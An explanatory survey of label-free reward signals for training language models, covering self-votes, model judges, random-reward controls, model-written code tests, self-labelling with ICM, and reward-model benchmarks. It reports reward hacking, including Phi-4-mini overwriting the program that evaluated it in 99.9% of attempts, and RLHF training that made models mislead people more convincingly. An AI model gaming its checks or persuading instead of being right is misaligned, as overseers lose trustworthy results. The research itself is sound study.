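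A little outside evidence can help a lot. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which known answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not if they chose them at random. In another study, the majority answer became the label only if a proof checker accepted it. Policies trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for policies trained on known answers.

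### A larger model as the judge

Another model can supply the outside evidence. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* uses Qwen3-8B to judge solutions by Galactica-125M, which is about one sixty-fourth its size. The judge is asked whether a solution is correct, and the reward depends on the gap between its log-probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so it gives a graded score in a single step. A second label-free reward comes from a reranker, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether a solution is correct.

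| Reward | Questions | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | 7,400 labelled | 30.48% |
| Judge | 385,000 unlabelled | 33.13% |
| Reranker | 385,000 unlabelled | 32.98% |
| Judge and reranker | 385,000 unlabelled | 40.71% |
| GPT-4's answers used as labels | the same 385,000 | 36.01% |
| Known answers, judge and reranker | both sets | 40.11% |

All three label-free runs beat training on the original labelled set, but they used 52 times as many questions. Training on GPT-4's answers to the same questions is a fairer comparison. The judge alone does worse than that, while the judge combined with the reranker does better. However, the reranker was trained on GSM8K, so its rewards depend indirectly on labels.

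A smaller experiment kept the number of questions equal by training Qwen3-0.6B on the same 919 old AIME problems, once with known answers and once with a larger judge's scores. Training with the judge's scores gave results 1.3 to 1.8 points higher on the AIME tests of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each test has only 30 problems, so this is weak evidence that the judge's graded scores are better than known answers, but it suggests that they are not much worse.

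The label-free runs could also collapse. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, three of the four runs with a single label-free reward collapsed, but none of the six combinations that also included labelled problems did. Even if the labels add few new facts, they help because a policy that starts to exploit the judge loses reward on the problems with known answers.

### Random rewards and the controls they demand

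A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a reward contains useful information. Gupta and Joshi discuss an experiment from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it trained on correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. When Zhao and colleagues tried random rewards as a control, training collapsed.

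One explanation is a side effect of the training algorithm. PPO and GRPO ignore further pushes on a token once its probability has changed by more than a set limit, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by 20%, so the limit never blocks an increase, but it does block some decreases. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so the limit leaves a net push towards whatever the policy already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of code, which seems to suit these problems.

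Qwen's training data may also have included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards make the model switch to retrieving memorized answers. A third view, also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, is that the bias from the limit is too small to matter and that strong models from any family can improve with such rewards. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

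The prompt can also account for part of the gain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that Qwen-Math models are very sensitive to prompt format, so leaving out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box can change the starting score substantially. Training may then restore behavior that the right prompt would have produced without training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with a mathematics instruction.

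Studies of label-free rewards therefore need a run with random rewards and a run that rewards only the answer's format, on more than one model family and on a test newer than the model. These controls can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own problems and learns from votes on the answers. Its accuracy on linear equations rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, but rewarding only the format raised it to 55.3%. On three-digit multiplication, votes raised accuracy from 79.1% to 94.8% and the format reward raised it only to 82.6%, so most of that gain came from the votes.

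Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Zuo and colleagues' Llama results are better evidence for votes as a reward than their larger Qwen gains, since random rewards do little for Llama. Comparing two rewards on the same Qwen policy is safer than comparing a trained policy with the untrained one, because any leaked answers help both runs. But if a random reward produces a gain of 21.4 points out of a possible 29.1, only 7.7 points remain to separate a good reward from a useless one.

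### Running the code

Votes and confidence are weak because they draw on the same knowledge that produced the answer. A policy can judge itself more reliably on tasks that are easier to check than to solve. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The player has to search for a combination but can check it with simple arithmetic. Policies that checked their own solutions kept improving. The accuracy of their checks fell around step 200, as the policies began to exploit them, and then recovered.

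Programming is a more useful case because a computer can run the program. A simple vote doesn't work well, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. A test that gives an input and the correct output can check any number of programs for that problem, while a preference label covers only one pair of answers. Tests therefore require far less human work per episode, but someone or something still has to know the correct output.

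Chen and colleagues had a model supply the tests too. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct wrote simple problems about lists of integers, each with five tests, and then tried to solve them. Its reward as solver was the share of tests its program passed. On 123 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, accuracy averaged over three runs rose from 32.0% to 39.1%, or about nine more problems solved. The study didn't include a control for code that rewarded only format, so the gain may partly come from better-formatted output.

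Rewarding confidence can also improve code, perhaps for that reason. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics with self-certainty as the reward, its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. Training with known mathematical answers gave 8.5%. Using self-certainty on programming problems also gave 15.3%, though in a shorter run with a lower learning rate. If the model were learning to program from the reward, programming problems would probably have helped more. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model first learned to write valid Python and only later to reason before writing code, which suggests that much of the early gain came from fewer unusable answers.

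### What weak and wrong tests teach

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and a model writes the five tests in the table. The last test is wrong, because the largest number in [−3, −1] is −1.

| Program | [1, 2, 3] → 3 | [4, 9] → 9 | [7] → 7 | [0, 5] → 5 | [−3, −1] → 0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.8 |
| Returns the last number | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.8 |
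| Starts from 0 and keeps any larger number | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1.0 |

The first four tests are weak because every list is in ascending order, so a program that only returns the last number scores the same as the correct one. The wrong test does more harm because it gives the highest reward to a program that fails on negative numbers. In Chen and colleagues' method, the model also earns a reward for writing a problem on which the solver passes some tests but not all. This should favour problems of medium difficulty, but the model earns the same reward for an easy problem with a wrong test.

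If test errors were random, they would mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi explain that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong programs accepted) − (share of correct programs rejected)

J is 1 minus the tests' two error rates, so tests that accept 10% of wrong programs and reject 20% of correct ones have a J of 0.7. If J is 0, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to write wrong programs. In one study with random errors and a J of 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Policies trained without errors scored 20.8.

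Real errors follow patterns, so the outcome depends on whether the policy can find and repeat the pattern. Human-written tests are often too weak. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection found that only about half of these were wrong. Training on such tests raised the reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points. The policy was rewarded for incorrect programs, but it did not learn to write more of them over 800 steps.

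Exploitable loopholes are much worse. When Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated it, it did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Model-written tests can also reject correct solutions. In one audit, language models wrote extra tests to close loopholes in existing test suites, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Reward models for code

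A developer can also train a reward model on test results, by treating the program that passes more tests as the chosen answer. *DeepSeekMath* did something similar with checked answers. The reward model could then score programs for problems that have no tests. Random mistakes in the tests might partly average out over many problems, but systematic ones would remain. For example, if most test suites lacked negative numbers, the reward model would probably learn to accept programs that mishandle them. A policy could also exploit the reward model in ways that wouldn't work on real tests.

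The size of the checking model seems to matter for code, as it did for Wang's judges in mathematics. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with a 4-billion-parameter checker levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter one.

Very little of this evidence compares an unsupervised reward model with a human-supervised one on code. Fan and colleagues and Gadetsky and colleagues used their reward models to train policies on mathematics, and Alizadeh and colleagues used theirs for moral questions. The most direct comparison is Wen and colleagues' second experiment, in which the Claude assistant trained against the unsupervised reward model scored lower on code than the one trained against the human-supervised reward model. The experiment did not include an assistant trained on model-written tests, which would have shown whether code needs either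 kind of reward model.

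## When do human labels carry something a base model lacks?

A test suite can't check the quality of a chat reply, so the standard for advice, poems or explanations has to come from people, either directly or through the text a base model trained on. That text apparently supplies much of the standard, since the Claude assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat than its human-supervised counterpart. Two experiments by Wen and colleagues help show where the text is not enough.

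### Sun poems and blog authors

The researchers designed the first experiment so that ICM would fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that one counted as better. The researchers described the task only as choosing the better poem. With ICM's labels, Llama 70B did no better than guessing, because a base model's concept of a good poem doesn't depend on whether the poem mentions the sun.

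The model could surely recognize the word "sun" and lacked only the information that the word mattered. One sentence in the task description would have supplied that information, and a few labelled pairs would probably have worked too. Human input was therefore essential, but a large set of labels was not needed. Labels matter more when people share a preference they can't put into words.

In the second experiment, five hired annotators tried to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man, and they were right only about 60% of the time. A Llama model fine-tuned on ICM's labels reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for golden labels and 77.0% for GPT-4o's labels. Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce ICM's result with its official code, but they found that the base model scored about 75% with a plain zero-shot prompt, so its advantage over the annotators doesn't depend on ICM.

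The golden labels in this experiment also came from people, since the bloggers had stated their own gender. The annotators had to guess it. Chat labels can differ in the same way. A user who followed advice knows whether it worked, while a contractor who only reads it has to judge how good it sounds. A base model is more likely to lack the user's knowledge than the contractor's judgment.

Wen and colleagues say that their method can elicit only concepts that are "salient" to the model. A concept is salient if the model readily uses it to predict labels, given the task description and some examples. Some concepts are more salient than others, so a model can represent a concept well and still use a more salient one to predict labels.

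### Why the most salient concept may be the wrong one

The case against relying on self-labelling has four steps:

1. Many different sets of labels satisfy the same logical rules.
2. Self-labelling favours a set that the base model finds easy to predict.
3. What the model finds easy to predict depends on its training text, the task description and the items.
4. The labels will therefore match people's intentions only if the intended concept is more salient than its rivals.

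The first two steps follow from how the methods work. On the last step, the usual defence is that people wrote most of the training text, so the most salient meaning of "helpful" should generally be close to what people mean. That is plausible for common concepts, but the most coherent view can be a minority one even when the model's knowledge of people is perfect.

In a simplified version of an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it and are split equally among four combinations of other choices, at 17.5% each. Mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, so a search for the most coherent answers would choose it, even though most people don't use mayonnaise.

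Their theory also connects a model's prior knowledge to the number of human labels needed. Suppose the model gives the complete set of intended labels a probability of 2^(−b). If a method balances agreement with N human labels against coherence, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

1 − √((4b + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing 80% accuracy takes about 1,300 labels if b is 10 and about 10,300 if b is 100. These numbers cover the worst case, and far fewer labels may be enough in practice. But the guarantee requires more human labels when the intended labels are less probable under the model, and there is no guarantee without any human labels.

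### An older objection, and ICM's answer

The objection predates ICM. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in a model's internal activity. It presents each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trains a small probe to turn the activity in each case into a probability. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

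(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is zero. The idea was that few features other than truth have this kind of consistency.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, there is a probe with zero loss. For example, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for questions with an odd number.

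The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. Unsupervised probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the prompts by the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion. The researchers expect later methods to have similar trouble, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

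Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It does rule out many arbitrary properties, since a base model probably couldn't predict labels based on, for example, the number of letters. But it doesn't rule out Alice's opinion, because after a few examples labelled according to her opinion, a model could easily predict the rest.

ICM outperformed CCS, scoring 77.0% to CCS's 67.0% on GSM8K and 68.0% to 53.0% on Alpaca, even though the researchers used the best layer and direction for each CCS probe. But neither dataset contained a planted distraction like Alice's opinion. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a probe inspired by mutual predictability, which performed about as well as CCS.

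In Canavan and colleagues' follow-up on harder datasets, the opinion of a professor, a character much like Alice, lowered most methods' scores by more than ten points. Changing the punctuation of one answer usually lowered scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The damage therefore seems to depend on how noticeable the distraction is.

Rewording the prompt often didn't help. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Bootstrapped prompting, the method in the study closest to ICM, was an exception on this task, but not when the choice was between truth and political leaning.

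Another test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as whether the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. An ideal method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions, so the mathematics would account for nearly all the variation in scores. For every unsupervised method, it accounted for less than 60%, where 50% would mean the scores were about equally confident on both.

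In chat, human labels can record disagreement over matters of taste. When the labels for a pair of responses are split almost evenly, a reward model trained on them learns only a small gap between the two scores. If a self-labelling method always picked the same response, the reward model would learn a large gap instead.

### A false belief, a local custom and a house style

Common false beliefs are a hard case because labels that follow what people usually say are also coherent. TruthfulQA would be the natural test, but golden labels leaked into ICM's result on it. Farquhar and colleagues found that unsupervised probes of a 70-billion-parameter model did better on TruthfulQA when the prompt described a professor who interprets questions literally and avoids common myths. Giving the instructions without the professor also helped. Careful wording can therefore make truth more salient without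 any labels. Human labels would help only if the labellers knew the belief was false or looked the answer up.

A custom that is common knowledge in one country may be rare in the training text. Mahbub and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked as well as golden labels on average across 13 countries, but results varied widely by country. Compared with zero-shot prompting, ICM's labels improved accuracy considerably for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. In the American survey, they improved accuracy for Democrats and Republicans but not significantly for Independents.

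The researchers then added four human labels for each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy. They chose the questions on which ICM was least confident, held those labels fixed and ran the search again. The table shows the resulting test accuracy in per cent, along with the accuracy for two other ways of choosing the questions.

| Choice of questions | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
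| ICM's least confident | 76 | 61 | 70 |
| Active learning | 72 | 54 | 37 |
| Random | 61 | 54 | 42 |

Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points, a surprisingly large gain from four labels, one for each of four splits of the data. The experiment used a single random seed, whereas the main experiments kept the best of several searches, so some of the gain may come from correcting a bad search. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show how much the labels contributed.

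A house style can be easy or impossible to elicit, depending on how unusual it is. Mahbub and colleagues tested four styles, including one that was direct and fact-first and another that was scholarly and nuanced. Llama 70B picked the preferred answer 78.7% of the time with ICM's examples and 79.2% with golden labels. Plenty of web text fits these styles. An unusual company rule would be more like the preference for sun poems, so the company would need to write it into the task description or label some examples.

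### Moral judgements

Alizadeh and colleagues found that base models can label many moral questions without human labels. Besides the Norm Bank, they used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios that test different kinds of moral reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy with a zero-shot prompt and with ICM.

| Model | Everyday morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 → 86 | 52 → 60 |
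| Mistral 7B | 67 → 96 | 49 → 60 |

On most ETHICS tasks, models fine-tuned on their own labels did about as well as those fine-tuned on human labels. In the utilitarian task, the model chooses which of two similar events is more pleasant, for example a game of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle or one that tired him out enough for a nap. Even Llama 70B improved only from 76% to 82% on this task.

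These results show that base models contain more moral knowledge than their zero-shot answers suggest, but not that this knowledge covers everyone's morals. The annotators for ETHICS came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and the benchmark excludes scenarios on which they disagreed. English-language web text probably covers the remaining scenarios unusually well.

A test of social bias is harder to interpret because the correct label was always True. It combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gives 8,094 statements in two wordings, "have the right" and "should have the right". Base models failed to affirm the right in 11.97% of cases, chat models in 9.85% and ICM in 4.1%. A method that labelled every statement True would make no errors, and giving everything the same label is ICM's best-known failure. Adding statements that should be False would show whether ICM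 had reduced bias.

### What people get wrong

Human labels are also a flawed standard, because labellers often disagree and can be wrong about facts. On the blog posts, the annotators' labels for a set of training examples were only 53.8% accurate, and prompts containing those labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

Labellers can also reward qualities that have little to do with how good an answer is, such as length or agreement with their own views. Base models have the same weaknesses without learning them from labellers. For example, they can follow a professor's opinion given in the prompt, which is similar to flattery.

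Length may even be a bigger problem for machine labels than for human ones. For *CHEEMS*, a project on Chinese reward models separate from the work on ICM, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from both people and GPT-4o. The answers people chose were on average 2% longer than those they rejected, while GPT-4o's choices were 16% longer. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different prompts.

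Persuasion is a more serious problem because reinforcement learning can make it worse. If labellers can't check an answer, they may reward a convincing mistake, and the policy then learns to make its mistakes more convincing. Canavan and colleagues cite an earlier paper by some of ICM's developers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. An unsupervised reward model would avoid this only where the base model can recognise mistakes that people miss. Otherwise, the policy could learn to persuade the reward model.

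### Labels from assistants

Labels from an assistant already trained on human feedback are a middle case, since they can pass on human mistakes as well as human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, names Constitutional AI as an influential early example. In that 2022 method from Anthropic, a model writes two answers, and an AI evaluator chooses between them according to written principles. A reward model is then trained on these choices. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM for the labelling step.

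In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared policies trained on AI feedback with policies trained on human feedback. People rated the two about equally on summarization and dialogue. More recent comparisons that use human judgement as the standard mostly evaluate labels and reward models, not finished assistants.

On Alpaca, GPT-4o's labels worked about as well as single human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train GPT-4o may limit its judgement. This is possible, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the two sets of labels contain the same mistakes.

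*CHEEMS* provides the best evidence that people are still needed. For its benchmark, different annotators each compared three of the five answers to a prompt, and an algorithm turned contradictory rankings into ties. The leading public reward model, which scored 93.8% on RewardBench, got only about 75% of these Chinese comparisons right. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on different sets of labels. The table shows its accuracy with each set, in per cent.

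| Training labels | Chinese public prompts | Chinese user instructions | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85.2 | 82.3 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o, filtered by a reward model trained on human labels | 83.7 | 82.1 | 90.9 |
| Human labels plus filtered and length-balanced GPT-4o labels | 85.7 | 83.2 | 91.9 |

The human labels produced the better reward model even though the GPT-4o set had about nine times as many comparisons. Part of its lead on the Chinese tests could come from using the same annotation procedure for the training and test labels. But the lead was just as large on RewardBench, which is in English and has its own labels, so the shared procedure can't explain all of it.

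The researchers also got most of the benefit of human labels by using them only to filter GPT-4o's labels. People may therefore need to label only enough comparisons to reveal an assistant's systematic mistakes. The experiment didn't include ICM, and a base model's own labels could have different mistakes from GPT-4o's. Running ICM on the same Chinese prompts would directly test whether a base model already has the preferences that GPT-4o's labels missed.

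## What do reward-model benchmarks measure?

*CHEEMS* showed that a reward model can do well on one benchmark and much worse on another. A score depends heavily on which comparisons the benchmark contains and who labelled them. This makes it harder to compare human-supervised and unsupervised reward models, because some benchmarks suit one kind better than the other.

### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so random guessing averages 50% accuracy.

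| Section | Items | Typical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a much weaker model's answer |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Two answers of similar quality, or a good answer and a polished one that misses the request |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer (490 items), or a helpful answer and a needless refusal (250) |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code and code with a bug (984), or a correct mathematical solution and a wrong one (447) |

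For most items, the label follows from how the researchers built the pair, and people then checked it. But GPT-4 decided which answer was right for some of the Chat Hard items, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out.

The overall score is usually the average of the four section scores, whatever the sections' sizes. Mathematics and code count equally within the Reasoning section. One Chat item therefore moves the overall score 5.5 times as much as one programming item. The original formula also included older preference datasets at half weight, which lowers most scores. The reward model ArmoRM scores 89.0% with these datasets included. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) leaves them out and reports 90.8% for the same model.

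### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 items. About 70% of its prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. Outside the Ties subset, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Subset | Items | The right answer | Who or what decided |
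|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when they agreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program, then a manual check |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the correct result | A vote among models' answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check |
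| Focus | 495 | Answers the question in the prompt | The researchers had models answer altered prompts to get the wrong answers |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several equally good answers | The researchers |

Ties is the only subset in which the size of the gaps between scores matters. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model scores red at 3.0, violet at 1.5 and brown, which is wrong, at 1.0. The model ranks both right answers above the wrong one, but it loses part of the credit because the gap between red and violet (1.5) is larger than the gap between violet and brown (0.5). A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by changing its answer from violet to red than from brown to violet.

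The final score is the plain average of the six subsets, so omitting the Ties subset can change it a lot. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation setting. For the smallest *Skywork-Reward-V2* model, omitting Ties would raise the average from 61.3% to 66.7%.

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from choosing among four answers instead of two. To pick the best of four, a reward model has to get three comparisons right. If it gets each one right 75% of the time and the comparisons are independent, it will succeed 0.75³ ≈ 42% of the time.

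Cubing a reward model's accuracy on pairs underestimates how often it picks the right answer from a set of four, because all three comparisons involve the same right answer. If the model scores that answer very highly, the answer will probably win all three. For example, a model that guesses is right on 50% of pairs, and cubing that gives 12.5%, but it picks the right answer from four 25% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 75% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 54% on sets of four. Differences in difficulty between prompts raise the figure further. A model that always succeeds on half the prompts and guesses on the rest also gets 75% of pairs right, but it picks the best of four 62.5% of the time.

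The same arithmetic shows that the new items are harder too. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 71.8% on RewardBench 2. Cubing 93.1% gives 81%, so the new format accounts for at most about 12 of the 21 points the model lost.

### What the other benchmarks add

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark with two parts. The preference part contains 16,038 comparisons made by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from one model, and a program or answer key determines which are right. The wrong answers are therefore mistakes that a model made on its own, like those a reward model has to score during training.

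With 32 answers per prompt, Frick and colleagues could also measure how best-of-N selection changes as N grows. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers once N became large, which a pairwise score wouldn't show.

**Style.** *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave a correct answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a copy made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

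The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings), which gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the more elaborate style in three "easy" comparisons, the styles match in three "normal" ones, and the wrong answer is more elaborate in three "hard" ones. A reward model that judged only by style would score 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal and 0% on hard, or 50% on average. The best model in 2024 scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% respectively.

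**Single steps.** For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise mark the first wrong step in solutions written by 12 models. The researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed, and discarded about 30%. Checking only the final answer would miss many of the errors in the remaining 3,400 solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems contain an error, compared with 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems.

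The F1 score has no fixed chance level. A seven-step solution has eight possible labels, including "no error", so guessing uniformly at random would score about 12.5%. A model that labels every solution correct scores 0.

### Which benchmarks still separate good models?

One 8-billion-parameter model from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series has some of the highest published scores on the first five tests in the table. The ProcessBench score is for o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues prompted to find the errors.

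| Benchmark | Guessing | High score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 97.8% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 96.0% |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 87.2% |
| PPE, preference | 50% | 79.8% |
| RewardBench 2 | about 25% | 86.5% |
| ProcessBench | depends on length | 87.9 (F1) |

RewardBench is saturated. *HelpSteer3-Preference* calls it no longer relevant for the best models, and a half-point gain near 93%, like the one reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, is within the margin of error. RM-Bench is also nearly saturated. The same Skywork model scores 93.5% even on the hard comparisons, and *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still lists the model's 96.0% average as the best.

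A score of 79.8% on PPE's preference part may leave less room for improvement than it appears to, because individual votes are noisy. If each voter is right about 84% of the time, as the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers implied, a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of the votes. Prompted reasoning models have probably come close to the limit on ProcessBench since 2024. Process reward models were far behind in 2024, when the best one in Zheng and colleagues' comparison scored 56.5.

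Reward models can still improve on RewardBench 2, mainly in precise instruction following, where the top Skywork model scores 67.8%. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports a top score of 84.1% for a conventional learned reward model. Following a particular user's preferences is harder still. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this ability, the best model scored below 76% in every domain.

The leading scores are not independent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench share a base model or were fine-tuned on very similar data. It is also hard to tell from these scores whether labels need to come from people, since the top model learned from both human and machine labels. Unsupervised reward models still score much lower, however. Fan and colleagues' best web-trained model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 57.0% on RewardBench 2, while a Skywork model built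 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen network scored 78.2%.

### How large does a gap have to be?

The two reward models in the Haiku experiment scored 75.0% and 72.2% on RewardBench. If these are averages of the four sections, the 95% margin of error for each score is

1.96 × √( Σ wᵢ² · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ )

where nᵢ is the number of items in a group, pᵢ is the accuracy on it and wᵢ is its weight. Chat, Chat Hard and Safety each have a weight of 1/4, and mathematics and code each have 1/8. With an accuracy of 75% in every group, the margin is 1.8 points. Treating the benchmark as one pool of 2,985 items would give 1.6, which is too small because the small Chat section counts as much as the large Reasoning section.

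The two models judged the same items, so the margin of error on the 2.8-point gap depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes were unrelated, that would happen on about 39% of items, and the margin would be 2.6 points. But the models were trained on the same comparisons, so they probably share many mistakes, which would make the margin smaller. If exactly one were right on 20% of items, for example, the margin would be 1.8 points. The gap is therefore probably not due to chance in which prompts the benchmark contains.

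Chance in training could also affect the scores. When the Skywork developers trained reward models on three similar datasets, the results differed by up to 0.6 points. The Haiku gap is several times larger, but the 0.6-point spread came from a different model and dataset. Repeated training runs would be the proper way to check whether chance explains the gap.

Scores on small subsets are less precise. Claude 4 Sonnet's 66% on Chat Hard with 5,000 human labels has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. On RewardBench 2, where 102 Ties items count as much as 495 Focus items, an overall score near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The one-point difference between Fan and colleagues' batch sizes of 32 and 16 could easily be noise.

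### Overlap with the training data

Test prompts can end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual check, a search for runs of words or characters that appear in both sets. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) found that 5,402 of its 80,000 training pairs had prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. More than a fifth of the benchmark's prompts (673) shared a run of more than seven words with the training data.

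The developers removed 4,957 of the pairs and retrained the reward models. Scores went up, so overlapping prompts don't always inflate a result. The increase may have come from removing poorly labeled pairs, or it may have been noise.

Where overlap does help, it should usually favour human-supervised reward models, because their training pairs come with labels, while ICM would have to label the same pairs itself. Contamination of the base model could help both kinds of reward model, but the unsupervised one relies more on what the base model has memorized. If the base model's training text contained the benchmark's problems and solutions, ICM could turn memorized answers into correct labels.

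New prompts reduce the problem. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations, and Frick and colleagues can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena whenever the old ones leak. Even without overlap, developers can tune a model to a benchmark by choosing the data and settings that score best on it. Malik and colleagues suspect that this happened with RewardBench, because its scores agreed less well with RewardBench 2 scores for other developers' models than for the models they trained themselves.

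### Length, formatting and human taste

Unlike RM-Bench, RewardBench doesn't balance style, so a preference for longer answers helps on its Chat section and hurts on Chat Hard. Several self-labelling methods pick up on length, so the Chat section probably favours unsupervised reward models. Testing ICM's reward models on RM-Bench would show how much they depend on style and would require no new training.

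PPE's two parts measure different things. On the correctness part, a "naive verbosity" baseline, which apparently judges by length alone, scored 46% on average and only 31% on code, so a preference for longer answers doesn't help there. The preference part scores reward models against human votes, which reflect any liking voters have for length or headings. A reward model trained on human votes can learn those tastes directly, which gives it an advantage that may be unrelated to correctness.

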